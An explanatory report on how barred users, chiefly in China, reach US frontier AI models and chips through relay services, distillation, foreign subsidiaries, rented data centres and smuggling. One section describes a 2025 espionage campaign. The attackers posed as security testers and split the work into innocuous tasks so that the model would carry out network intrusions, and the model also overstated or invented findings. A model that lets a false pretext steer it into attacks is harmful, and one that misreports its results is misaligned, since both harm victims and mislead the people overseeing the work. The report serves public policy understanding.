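# Restricting third-party access to frontier AI models and computing power

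## What is third-party access to frontier AI, and why do governments try to restrict it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Building one requires large quantities of advanced chips, and only a small number of companies do it, nearly all of them American or Chinese. The United States government and some of the American companies try to keep certain states, firms and groups from getting the models or the chips. Third-party access means that an excluded user gets them through someone else, such as a reseller, a subsidiary abroad, a rented data centre, a front company or a partner that takes its money.

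Every case involves a provider, which supplies the model or the chips; a barred user, whom a law or the provider's own terms exclude; and an intermediary, which deals with the provider and passes the benefit on to the barred user. It is not always obvious who plays which role. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies confirmed in July 2026 that they supply advanced AI to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, three of China's largest technology companies. OpenAI blocks direct use from mainland China, so an engineer at Tencent's head office cannot simply open an account, but the Singapore unit can. The unit may be an ordinary customer with a Chinese owner, or it may be an intermediary for the head office. That depends on what it does with its access after the sale, which the seller sees only in part.

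### Weights, APIs and chips

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Some models have trillions of them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model privately, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Some companies, including Moonshot, publish their weights. The leading American companies mostly keep their best models' weights private and sell access through an API (application programming interface). The customer's software sends a request over the internet, the provider's servers run the model, and the customer receives only the output. The provider can therefore log requests, refuse them or close the account,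 though it knows about the customer only what it can learn from the sign-up details and the traffic.

Access to chips similarly takes two forms. A company can own chips, which someone has to ship to it, or rent time on chips in someone else's data centre. The two are nearly equivalent for training a model, because the computation is the same and only the finished weights have to be transferred.

US export law has treated these four things very differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Its rules on owned chips are the oldest. Since November 2023, a supplier has needed a BIS licence to send advanced chips to any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the recipient itself is elsewhere.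 Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains this rule, which BIS restated in May 2026.

For years, that requirement did not cover rented chips. Chinese companies could lawfully rent computing power in data centres abroad, including in Southeast Asia, because the chips were never sent to them. The agency moved to close this gap in November 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The new rule applies to the supply of chips rather than to the rental contract. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in the embargoed countries.

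The US government now has a detailed licensing system for chips but no standing export classification for the models that companies train on them. In January 2025 BIS created a classification for the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, but exempted published weights. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, BIS did not believe any existing model met the threshold when it wrote the rule. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the wider package of rules that included it, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the classification, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

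API access matters partly because customers can save a model's answers and use them to train a weaker model, a technique called distillation. Suppose a company sends a frontier model a hundred thousand mathematics problems and trains its own model to produce the same worked solutions. The weaker model picks up some of the stronger one's skill at a fraction of the original cost, without anyone having copied the weights. Companies routinely distill their own models, but the dispute is over distilling a competitor's. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, said in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, figures that Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, repeated. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which helps to explain why the traffic is hard to spot one account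 at a time. When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to the headline of PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

### The four routes

The simplest route is reselling model access. An intermediary opens accounts that the provider accepts and passes other people's requests through them. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI described a grey market of these relay services, known as "transfer stations", in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They wrote that the stations let users in China get past geographic blocks and make requests hard to trace.

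A foreign subsidiary can sign the contract in its own name without giving any false information, because it is a real company with a real address in a permitted country.

A user who wants to train or run its own model but cannot import the chips can rent access to chips already in other countries.

A barred party can hide its role in a transaction by funding it through a partner, perhaps a start-up or a research institute. The partner buys the access or trains the model, and the barred party collects the result later. BIS seems to have had this in mind in November 2026. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the new rule also counts computing power that a data centre provides to customers who train or supply models for companies in the embargoed countries.

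These routes are easy to combine. For example, a subsidiary in one country can rent chips in a second and use them to train a model on answers it bought through a relay service in a third.

### Who sets the limits

For most American AI models, access from China is blocked by the companies' own terms of service, though reports often attribute the block to US law. *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* (2026), in the Indian newspaper the Free Press Journal, credits "current US rules" with restricting access from China. But the Singapore sales broke no US law, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation. Washington had by then restricted a few of the newest models, but it had no general ban on the use of American AI software by companies with headquarters in China, even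 those on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The parent companies of all three Singapore units are on that list.

Each company writes its own terms, so the terms differ. OpenAI permits some Chinese-owned firms to use its tools in places where it believes it can enforce safeguards and monitor for misuse. Google offers its services in Singapore and Hong Kong but forbids distillation. Anthropic's terms are much stricter. They already excluded users in China, and in September 2025 the company extended the exclusion to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions, wherever that organisation operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) attributes the change to Chinese companies' continued use of the service through subsidiaries in other countries. As a result, in July 2026 Tencent's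 Singapore unit could buy from two of the three leading American providers but had no permitted way to buy from Anthropic.

A user who breaks a provider's terms of use risks losing the account and perhaps a civil suit, while a supplier who breaks export law risks fines and prosecution. A company can also rewrite its terms quickly and without public consultation, and the customers it drops have no appeal. Even the three security agencies, in their September 2026 advisory, described the Chinese companies' use of proxies as a violation of the American companies' terms of use.

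### The reasons for restriction

When BIS issued its January 2025 rule, the Commerce Department cited chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, mass surveillance and human rights abuses, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. Since then, officials and companies have mostly talked about cyberattacks, military use and competition.

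The best-documented cyberattack using frontier AI is a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and made public that November. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

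The operators chose each target, and their software broke the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were testing a client's defences. Claude mapped the networks, found weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them, tried stolen credentials on other systems and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People stepped in mainly to approve the move from one stage to the next. In one sequence Anthropic described, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Over ten days the company traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified the victims and the authorities.

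During the campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work or "discoveries" that were already public, so the operators had to check everything. The 80 to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and only Anthropic had the logs. Woodward and Rogoyski, computer scientists at the University of Surrey, say that the attackers relied largely on open-source tools, and that the AI-run campaigns seen so far have exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. They think the novelty lay in the volume and the coordination.

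The case is mixed evidence for access restrictions. It shows that a barred user can do real harm with a commercial model. But Anthropic already excluded companies in China when the campaign ran, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), and the group still gained access. Anthropic did not explain in its report how the group had obtained its accounts. It could end the group's use of Claude because the model ran on its own servers, where it could see the traffic, but nobody could have done so if the group had held the weights.

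An attacker barred from closed models can also use a model with published weights, though a July 2026 test suggests it would be less capable. British and American government evaluators ran one such model, Kimi K3, against a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to get through. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven out of ten. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the closed models' advantage for a paying customer is probably smaller.

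The military argument rests more on law than on incidents. Anthropic reasons that Chinese companies have legal duties to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees may want, and that a subsidiary in Singapore cannot escape the pressure on its parent. Applications that such a firm builds with Claude could therefore end up serving the Chinese military, though Anthropic named no instance of this when it changed its terms. This reasoning explains why the rule is based on ownership, since a firm's good record does not remove the risk that a government could compel it to cooperate.

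Competition is the reason that officials state most openly, and it fits least well with the others. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives committee on China, welcomed the November 2026 chip rule, saying it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). In its own announcement, BIS gives only national security as a reason (BIS, 2026). The choice of reason affects who should be excluded. Fear of cyberattacks justifies excluding hackers and the agencies behind them, whereas a wish to stay ahead justifies excluding a peaceful Chinese software company because it is good at its job. Anthropic gives both kinds of reason in a single announcement, and it competes with some of the firms it excludes.

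### The objection from nationality

Critics say that rules of this kind restrict people and companies by nationality or ownership, regardless of what they do. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access", OpenAI told the Financial Times in defence of its Singapore sales. OpenAI had a financial interest in those sales, but that does not affect whether its argument is sound.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from its two newest models. The order did not distinguish between a British hospital and a contractor for the Chinese army. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.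 Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, complained of "access that can be switched off overnight by a foreign government", in remarks quoted by Marta Granados Hernández for CEPA, a Washington think tank. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that such cut-offs push other countries towards Chinese models with published weights. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's models.

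Defenders of status-based rules reply that conduct is hard to see. The 2025 attackers posed as security testers, which worked for a time, and a provider that waits for proof of bad conduct may get it only after the theft. A provider that knows a customer answers to a hostile government can act in advance. But people who will lie about their purpose will also lie about who they are, so a nationality rule burdens most the customers who answer honestly.

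Exempting allies is the obvious fix. At the G7 summit that same month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the latest models. Granados Hernández doubts that this would reassure allies, because they would have to compete for a place on the trusted list and Washington could remove them at any time.

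## How do barred users reach frontier models through resellers and relay services?

Nationality rules and exemptions for allies do little about customers the provider never sees. A relay service hides its customers in China behind a server in a country where the provider does business. They usually pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, China's two main payment apps. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, found relays operating openly on the shopping site Taobao, GitHub and Telegram, selling access to Claude for as little as a tenth of Anthropic's price.

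Some companies, such as OpenRouter, lawfully resell access to many providers' models through one interface, under agreements with those providers. A relay service has no such agreement and breaks the provider's terms. It usually also breaks Chinese law, which requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment. Qian writes that most relays skip these steps without punishment, though the risk of punishment grows with the size of the business.

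### The supply chain

Most people in this trade handle only one or two steps of it. Account merchants acquire accounts with the provider in bulk and resell them, while other specialists supply credentials and means of payment. The relay operator spreads its customers' requests across a pool of these accounts and replaces any that the provider closes. Some of these customers are resellers who buy access wholesale and sell it in small amounts on Taobao. The rest are individual developers, companies that route internal work through the relay, and software makers who build the model into their own products.

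No one in the chain sees all of it. The account merchant generally has no contact with the people whose requests run through the accounts. The provider can read every request, but the network address and account details belong to the relay and its suppliers, so they don't identify the person who wrote it. The relay operator can read both the requests and the answers. When the customer uses a programming agent, these include source code and a record of which solutions worked. The customer sees a model's name, a price and an answer, but has no reliable way to check that the answer came from that model.

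Because the work is split up like this, closing one operator changes little. The provider can ban the operator's accounts, but the merchants have more to sell, the customers still want access, and anyone can download the software that runs a relay. Qian estimates that suppliers can set up a replacement within hours. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a single network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced accounts as the company banned them. Bans also do not seem to deter users by making relay access expensive. Lawfare reports that users in China pay as much as 70 to 90% below the official price.

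### Why relay access is cheap

Oddly, model access costs less after passing through two or three middlemen. Chinese developers explain this with the phrase "one fish, three meals", meaning that the operator earns money from the same customer in three ways.

Operators have low costs. Some divide one flat-rate subscription among several users, because a subscription costs far less than the same usage at the per-request price. Others resell unused quota, free trial credit or discounts meant for companies and universities. Some use accounts opened with stolen credit cards, which cost them almost nothing, though Qian could not establish how common this is. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, adds that some resellers pass requests through other companies' unprotected support chatbots, and those companies pay the bill.

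An operator can also charge for an expensive model but supply a cheap one, and it can keep the logs. A long programming session with Claude that includes its reasoning and a solution the user accepted is good training material for another model. Several Chinese developers say that the profit comes from the logs and that cheap access is only a way to attract customers. Qian found this plausible but could not verify that operators systematically sell logs, or to whom. Collections of Claude's reasoning circulate on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but their origin is unclear. If operators do sell their logs, programmers in China who use relays may be helping to train a competing model without knowing it.

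The discounts also seem to hurt Chinese model developers, the companies that American restrictions are supposed to hold back. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, written by a relay user there, reports that the most reputable relays charge $7.50 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output from Claude Opus 4.8. The Chinese company Zhipu charges $4.20 for its own GLM-5.2 and, by this user's account, struggles to compete. These figures come from a single user.

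### What customers receive

The most careful evidence on swapped models comes from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from CISPA, a German research centre for information security. The study started with papers from two 2024 AI conferences that had published their code. It looked for code that named an official model but sent requests to an unofficial address, then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses. This turned up 17 relay services, which the study calls shadow APIs, in the code of 187 research papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places where access is restricted, such as China.

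The team audited three of the 17 relays in depth between September and December 2025. (Qian's article gives 17 as the number audited, but that is the number the team found.) They bought access to eight models from each, which gave 24 combinations of relay and model to compare with the official versions.

The largest gap was in medicine. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical licensing questions correctly through the official API, but only about 37% through each of the three relays. On a legal reasoning test, the same model scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the relays. On mathematics and science questions, one relay stayed within 2.64 points of the official scores on average, but another fell 40 points short on contest mathematics with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

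Zhang and colleagues checked which model was answering with a fingerprinting tool, which sends a fixed set of queries and compares the replies with those of known models. The tool was right 96% of the time on servers that the researchers had set up themselves. Eleven of the 24 combinations failed the check. Seven of these matched a weaker or older model than the one advertised. The other four matched a newer or larger model from the same company, which does not obviously cheat the customer, although one relay was charging about seven times the official price for one of these.

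The medical result that Qian cites as evidence of model swapping probably has a different cause. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three relays, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays supplied the real model but switched off or reduced its reasoning to save money. Some fingerprint matches are also hard to take literally. The model sold as GPT-5 at two relays matched GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model with published weights, yet its score on contest mathematics fell by only 2 to 8 points. A model that small could hardly come so close to GPT-5, so the test may have correctly detected a problem but misidentified its cause.

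Price had no detectable relation to quality across the 24 combinations. The team chose the three relays for their popularity and range of models and makes no claim about the other 14. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the team finished writing.

China's Ministry of State Security warned developers about some of the same risks on 8 June 2026. It said that some relays are legitimate, but that others lacked proper qualifications and stored users' data without adequate encryption, so the data could be leaked or sold. It advised developers to choose authorised platforms (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* reports that the ministry also mentioned bait-and-switch models and backdoors for espionage. Both governments therefore object to relays, but Beijing worries about Chinese data going abroad, while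 Washington worries about China gaining American capabilities.

### How large the market is

Team Cymru, an American internet security company, scanned for servers running relay software in the summer of 2026. Press reports of its study give both 10,800 and 80,000 servers because the researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in an eight-day window of scanning data, and their count later grew to more than 80,000 (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*). Their detailed findings describe the first group, nearly all of which ran one of two related open-source programs. Those 10,867 relays were spread across 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so no single host could remove most of the market by cancelling contracts.

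One operator can run many relays, and a few friends can share one, so the number of sellers could be far below 80,000. The traffic data cover a much smaller sample. In one cluster of 304 relays in the United States, the researchers saw connections from more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong. Over eight days in late August, those addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7.

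Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API and uploaded 58 times as much data as they downloaded. The researchers said the volume could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but they could not see the contents and so could not confirm distillation. Ordinary coding work would also produce far more upload than download, because a programming agent typically resends the files and the conversation so far with every request.

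Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) reports that 40% of the 100 relay services it surveyed accepted both ordinary money and cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, whose value follows a currency such as the dollar. Payments from wallets that the company suspects of Chinese links rose above normal in the days after American companies released new models, though it concedes that its data cannot confirm what caused the increases. Chainalysis sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, so it benefits when the problem looks like one those tools can solve. Most of the services surveyed took no cryptocurrency, so this kind of analysis would miss their customers' payments.

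### Organised distillation

Qian's list of relay customers includes professors, students, hobbyists and working programmers, who want a better or cheaper tool. A much smaller group wants to train a rival model, and its individual requests look like everyone else's. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning, which anyone might send once. When hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all exercising the same narrow skill, someone is probably collecting training data. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues methods of attack, notes in its entry on *AI Service Proxies* that relays make this pattern harder to find by mixing the two kinds of traffic. The network with more than 20,000 accounts mixed its traffic this way, so a ban on its accounts would also have cut off customers who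 had nothing to do with distillation.

Anthropic made its first detailed accusation in February 2026, against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers and to write "censorship-safe" replies to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic also said it caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, it said, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours.

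The US government took up the accusation on 23 April 2026, when the White House issued a memo warning that Chinese entities were running "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns through "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". Qian thinks the White House and Anthropic both mistook the relays for something a few laboratories had built for distillation. She describes the laboratories as customers of a much larger market that would exist without them. If she is right, action against the laboratories would leave most relay services running.

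In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name). According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), the agencies said these companies had systematically mined American models since 2024, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), published two days later, named seven companies, adding Xiaomi and SenseTime and leaving out StepFun.

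The counts in the table are Anthropic's, and the September figures are as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February disclosure | Exchanges with Claude, September disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | more than 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | more than 23 million, May to July |
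| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | more than 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | not accused | more than 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | accused again |

The four September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges. Alibaba's share came from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 43,000 exchanges per account, compared with fewer than 700 per account in the February campaigns. Anthropic could link Alibaba's accounts because they all sent the same instruction, which made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the recorded reasoning to train its Qwen models.

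Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek acted as relays themselves. Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as if its own Kimi model had written them. Over ten days it sent about 300,000 requests this way through 5,380 accounts, most of them in Singapore and Japan. DeepSeek did something similar with people who used its models through third-party programming tools. The customers got a better model than they had asked for, but their questions went to an American company. Exame reports that some of these questions contained sensitive information from individuals, multinational companies and people linked to governments. Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told its customers.

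These redirected requests make the totals harder to interpret. When Moonshot passes a customer's question to Claude, that counts as an exchange, but it is distillation only if Moonshot trains on the answer. Anthropic also identified the companies from logs that only it holds, and it competes with every firm it accused. The government advisory lends some support because it covers models from three other American developers, although the agencies probably relied partly on what the developers told them.

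Zhipu's behaviour suggests that a model's own defences can have some effect. The company first targeted the cyberattack skills of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but switched to the older Opus 4.6 because Fable's safeguards were harder to get past.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, provides evidence that does not depend on any American company's logs. The reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them and building 10,750 examples to further train a Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other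 than Chinese. Chinese companies have since developed software to automate such work.

These documents show that distillation of American models is common and that researchers have published it under their own names, but not that anyone used relays or fraudulent accounts. The Shanghai project also shows that a team may need few answers, so the number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a laboratory gained.

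### The replies

When TechInformed reported the February accusation, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to it publicly or answered requests for comment. Meituan, a food-delivery company, had also used GPT-4o to produce training material. Meituan, Alibaba and Shanghai Jiao Tong University did not respond to Reuters.

Beijing has responded with different emphasis in public and in private. The Chinese embassy publicly dismissed the White House's April accusation as slander. At talks in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that some collection of American models' output could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to a US official cited by AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting in cases of theft, but made no concrete commitment. Chinese government documents encourage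 distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they do not tell companies to distill American models.

Much of this reply is fair, since distillation itself is not illegal, but it does not address the narrower charge of using false accounts and using a competitor's output in breach of the competitor's terms. An Alibaba engineer who buys GPT-4o access through a permitted subsidiary and trains a small model on the answers may break a contract, and one who does this through thousands of fraudulent accounts has also deceived the seller.

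The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has achieved. The US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Shanghai researchers warned their colleagues that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

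## How do barred users obtain computing power in other countries?

A company that distills a competitor's model still needs chips to train its own. Nvidia, the American company that designs the most sought-after AI chips, cannot ship its best ones to China without a licence, so Chinese firms get computing power through third countries in two ways. One is diversion, in which a buyer in a permitted country takes delivery of the chips and someone then moves them to China. The other is rental, in which the chips stay in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia and engineers in Beijing use them remotely.

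### What the law forbids

Anyone who moves a controlled chip to China without a licence breaks US export law. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) quotes the US government's principle that "the law follows the goods", meaning the rules bind a Malaysian reseller as well as the American seller.

Responsibility gets weaker with each sale. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from companies that build its chips into servers, such as Supermicro, Dell and Gigabyte, and others from small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does later unless they had "knowledge" that it meant to divert the chips. A seller that notices warning signs must ask questions and may not deliberately avoid the answers. BIS can fine a foreign reseller on its own authority, but the Justice Department usually can't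 put one on trial unless another government hands the person over.

The transit countries enforce their own laws, which are looser. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors charge people with lying to suppliers. Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips and has required one to re-export them only since July 2025, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. Selling the chips is legal inside China.

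Rental was harder to classify. The 2023 licence rule covered chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, but BIS did not specify whether that included chips whose Malaysian owner planned to rent them to such an entity (National Law Review, 2026). In several advisory opinions since 2009, BIS had also taken the view that it could not control cloud services, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another think tank, could therefore describe these rentals in May 2026 as neither clandestine nor illicit. Since November 2026, BIS has maintained that its 2023 rule covered some of them all along.

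### Why renting grew

Chinese companies had less reason to rent computing power abroad while they could still buy chips. Until October 2022 Nvidia could sell them the A100, then a leading chip, and for a year after that it sold them versions of its best chips with slower chip-to-chip connections. When BIS banned those too, Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with about 15% of the arithmetic power of the H200 sold elsewhere. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington restricted that chip in April 2025.

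The US government relented on the H20 in July 2025, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip. In December, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% cut of the sales. Nearly a year later, Nvidia was selling only small amounts there, partly because the Chinese government was slow to approve purchases, according to *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times.

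Renting computing power abroad avoided both governments' obstacles. TechSpot reported that Chinese AI developers moved steadily to data centres abroad after April 2025. They leased capacity from non-Chinese operators that owned the chips, an arrangement a data-centre executive in Singapore called "an obvious choice" for customers who wanted the best hardware without breaking the rules. The Carnegie Endowment reported that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 B200s, which are part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. No one may ship Blackwell chips to China without a licence. ByteDance arranged a $2.5 billion deal through Malaysia, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*. Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity being built in Southeast Asia for five to seven years.

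Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand all came to rank regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, higher than the size of their economies would suggest, according to the National Law Review. But import figures don't show who uses the chips. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and some of the imported chips have probably gone on to China.

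### How much computing power China gets

Researchers count chips in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak arithmetic speed with that of Nvidia's H100. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. The unit undervalues some chips, including the H20, which is slow at arithmetic but good at running a trained model.

ChinaTalk's tally covers every source of supply. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, separately estimated smuggling through the end of 2025 in *Diversion and resale* (2026).

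| Source of computing power | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | ChinaTalk |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | ChinaTalk |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Epoch AI |

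ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent more than twice as much computing power abroad as they have legally imported. The rental figure comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity to produce a range of possible totals. ChinaTalk used tender documents and press reports to set a plausible range of sizes for each overseas cluster that Chinese companies are known or thought to use. The largest unknown was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American company Oracle. A final multiplier allowed for unreported clusters. ChinaTalk calls this estimate "the mother of all uncertainties".

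*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post on The Substrate, reaches a lower figure by a simpler method. Its lower bound is the rentals described in press reports, company announcements and earnings calls, and its upper bound is all the capacity available for commercial rent. The upper bound is far larger than anything reported, and the post estimates about 670,000 H100-equivalents if the reports are accurate. IAPS calculates that this would raise China's computing power by about 60%, which implies that China has only about 1.1 million H100-equivalents without renting. ChinaTalk's other three categories add up to 1.8 million, so its much larger rental figure is an increase of only 57%.

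ChinaTalk also published a second, independent estimate, calculated from the computing power needed to train and run China's models. Its total was almost the same, 2.8 million. This gives some support to the total, but not to the estimate of how much of it is rented.

Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centres in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models, according to the Carnegie Endowment. ChinaTalk questions whether Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of network delays between China and the data centres. These delays should matter little, since the chips in a training run communicate mainly with each other, inside the data centre.

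Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling at both the export and receiving ends of the trade. For the export end, it added up the cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had gone missing or gone to China, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it on the assumption, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered. The resulting estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

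The estimate from the Chinese side was about 700,000. It is the number of dealers multiplied by the number of chips each one sells in a year, both taken from press investigations, plus an allowance for companies that arrange their own imports. Combining this with the other estimate produced the figure of 660,000.

The range is wide largely because nobody knows whether investigators find a tenth of the smuggled chips or most of them. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total, and the Megaspeed case is based on journalism rather than charges. ChinaTalk's estimate is a weak check on Epoch AI's because both draw on an earlier model from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A single new case can also change the estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's middle estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro charges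 became public.

### Smuggling prosecutions

The Supermicro case is the largest. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected with the company, alleging that they steered $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. The front company allegedly lacked the capacity to store or use so many servers and sent most of them to China through brokers. Prosecutors gave a specific value only for the servers that reached China in April and May 2025, which were worth $510 million. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips.

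To prepare for inspections, the defendants also allegedly set out non-working dummy servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of the servers already in China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm while the inspectors were there. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check that the equipment runs and look for tampered labels.

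The cases that have ended in convictions are much smaller. Hao Global, also on Epoch AI's list, reached a plea deal over chips that included 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, about 2% of the number alleged in the Supermicro case.

In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, with smuggling 74 Blackwell servers worth nearly $40 million into China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued in 2025 that Blackwell systems were too heavy to smuggle, at nearly two tonnes each. One defendant asked for the driver to prepare a forklift, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. The servers went by sea, by air and by truck from Hong Kong.

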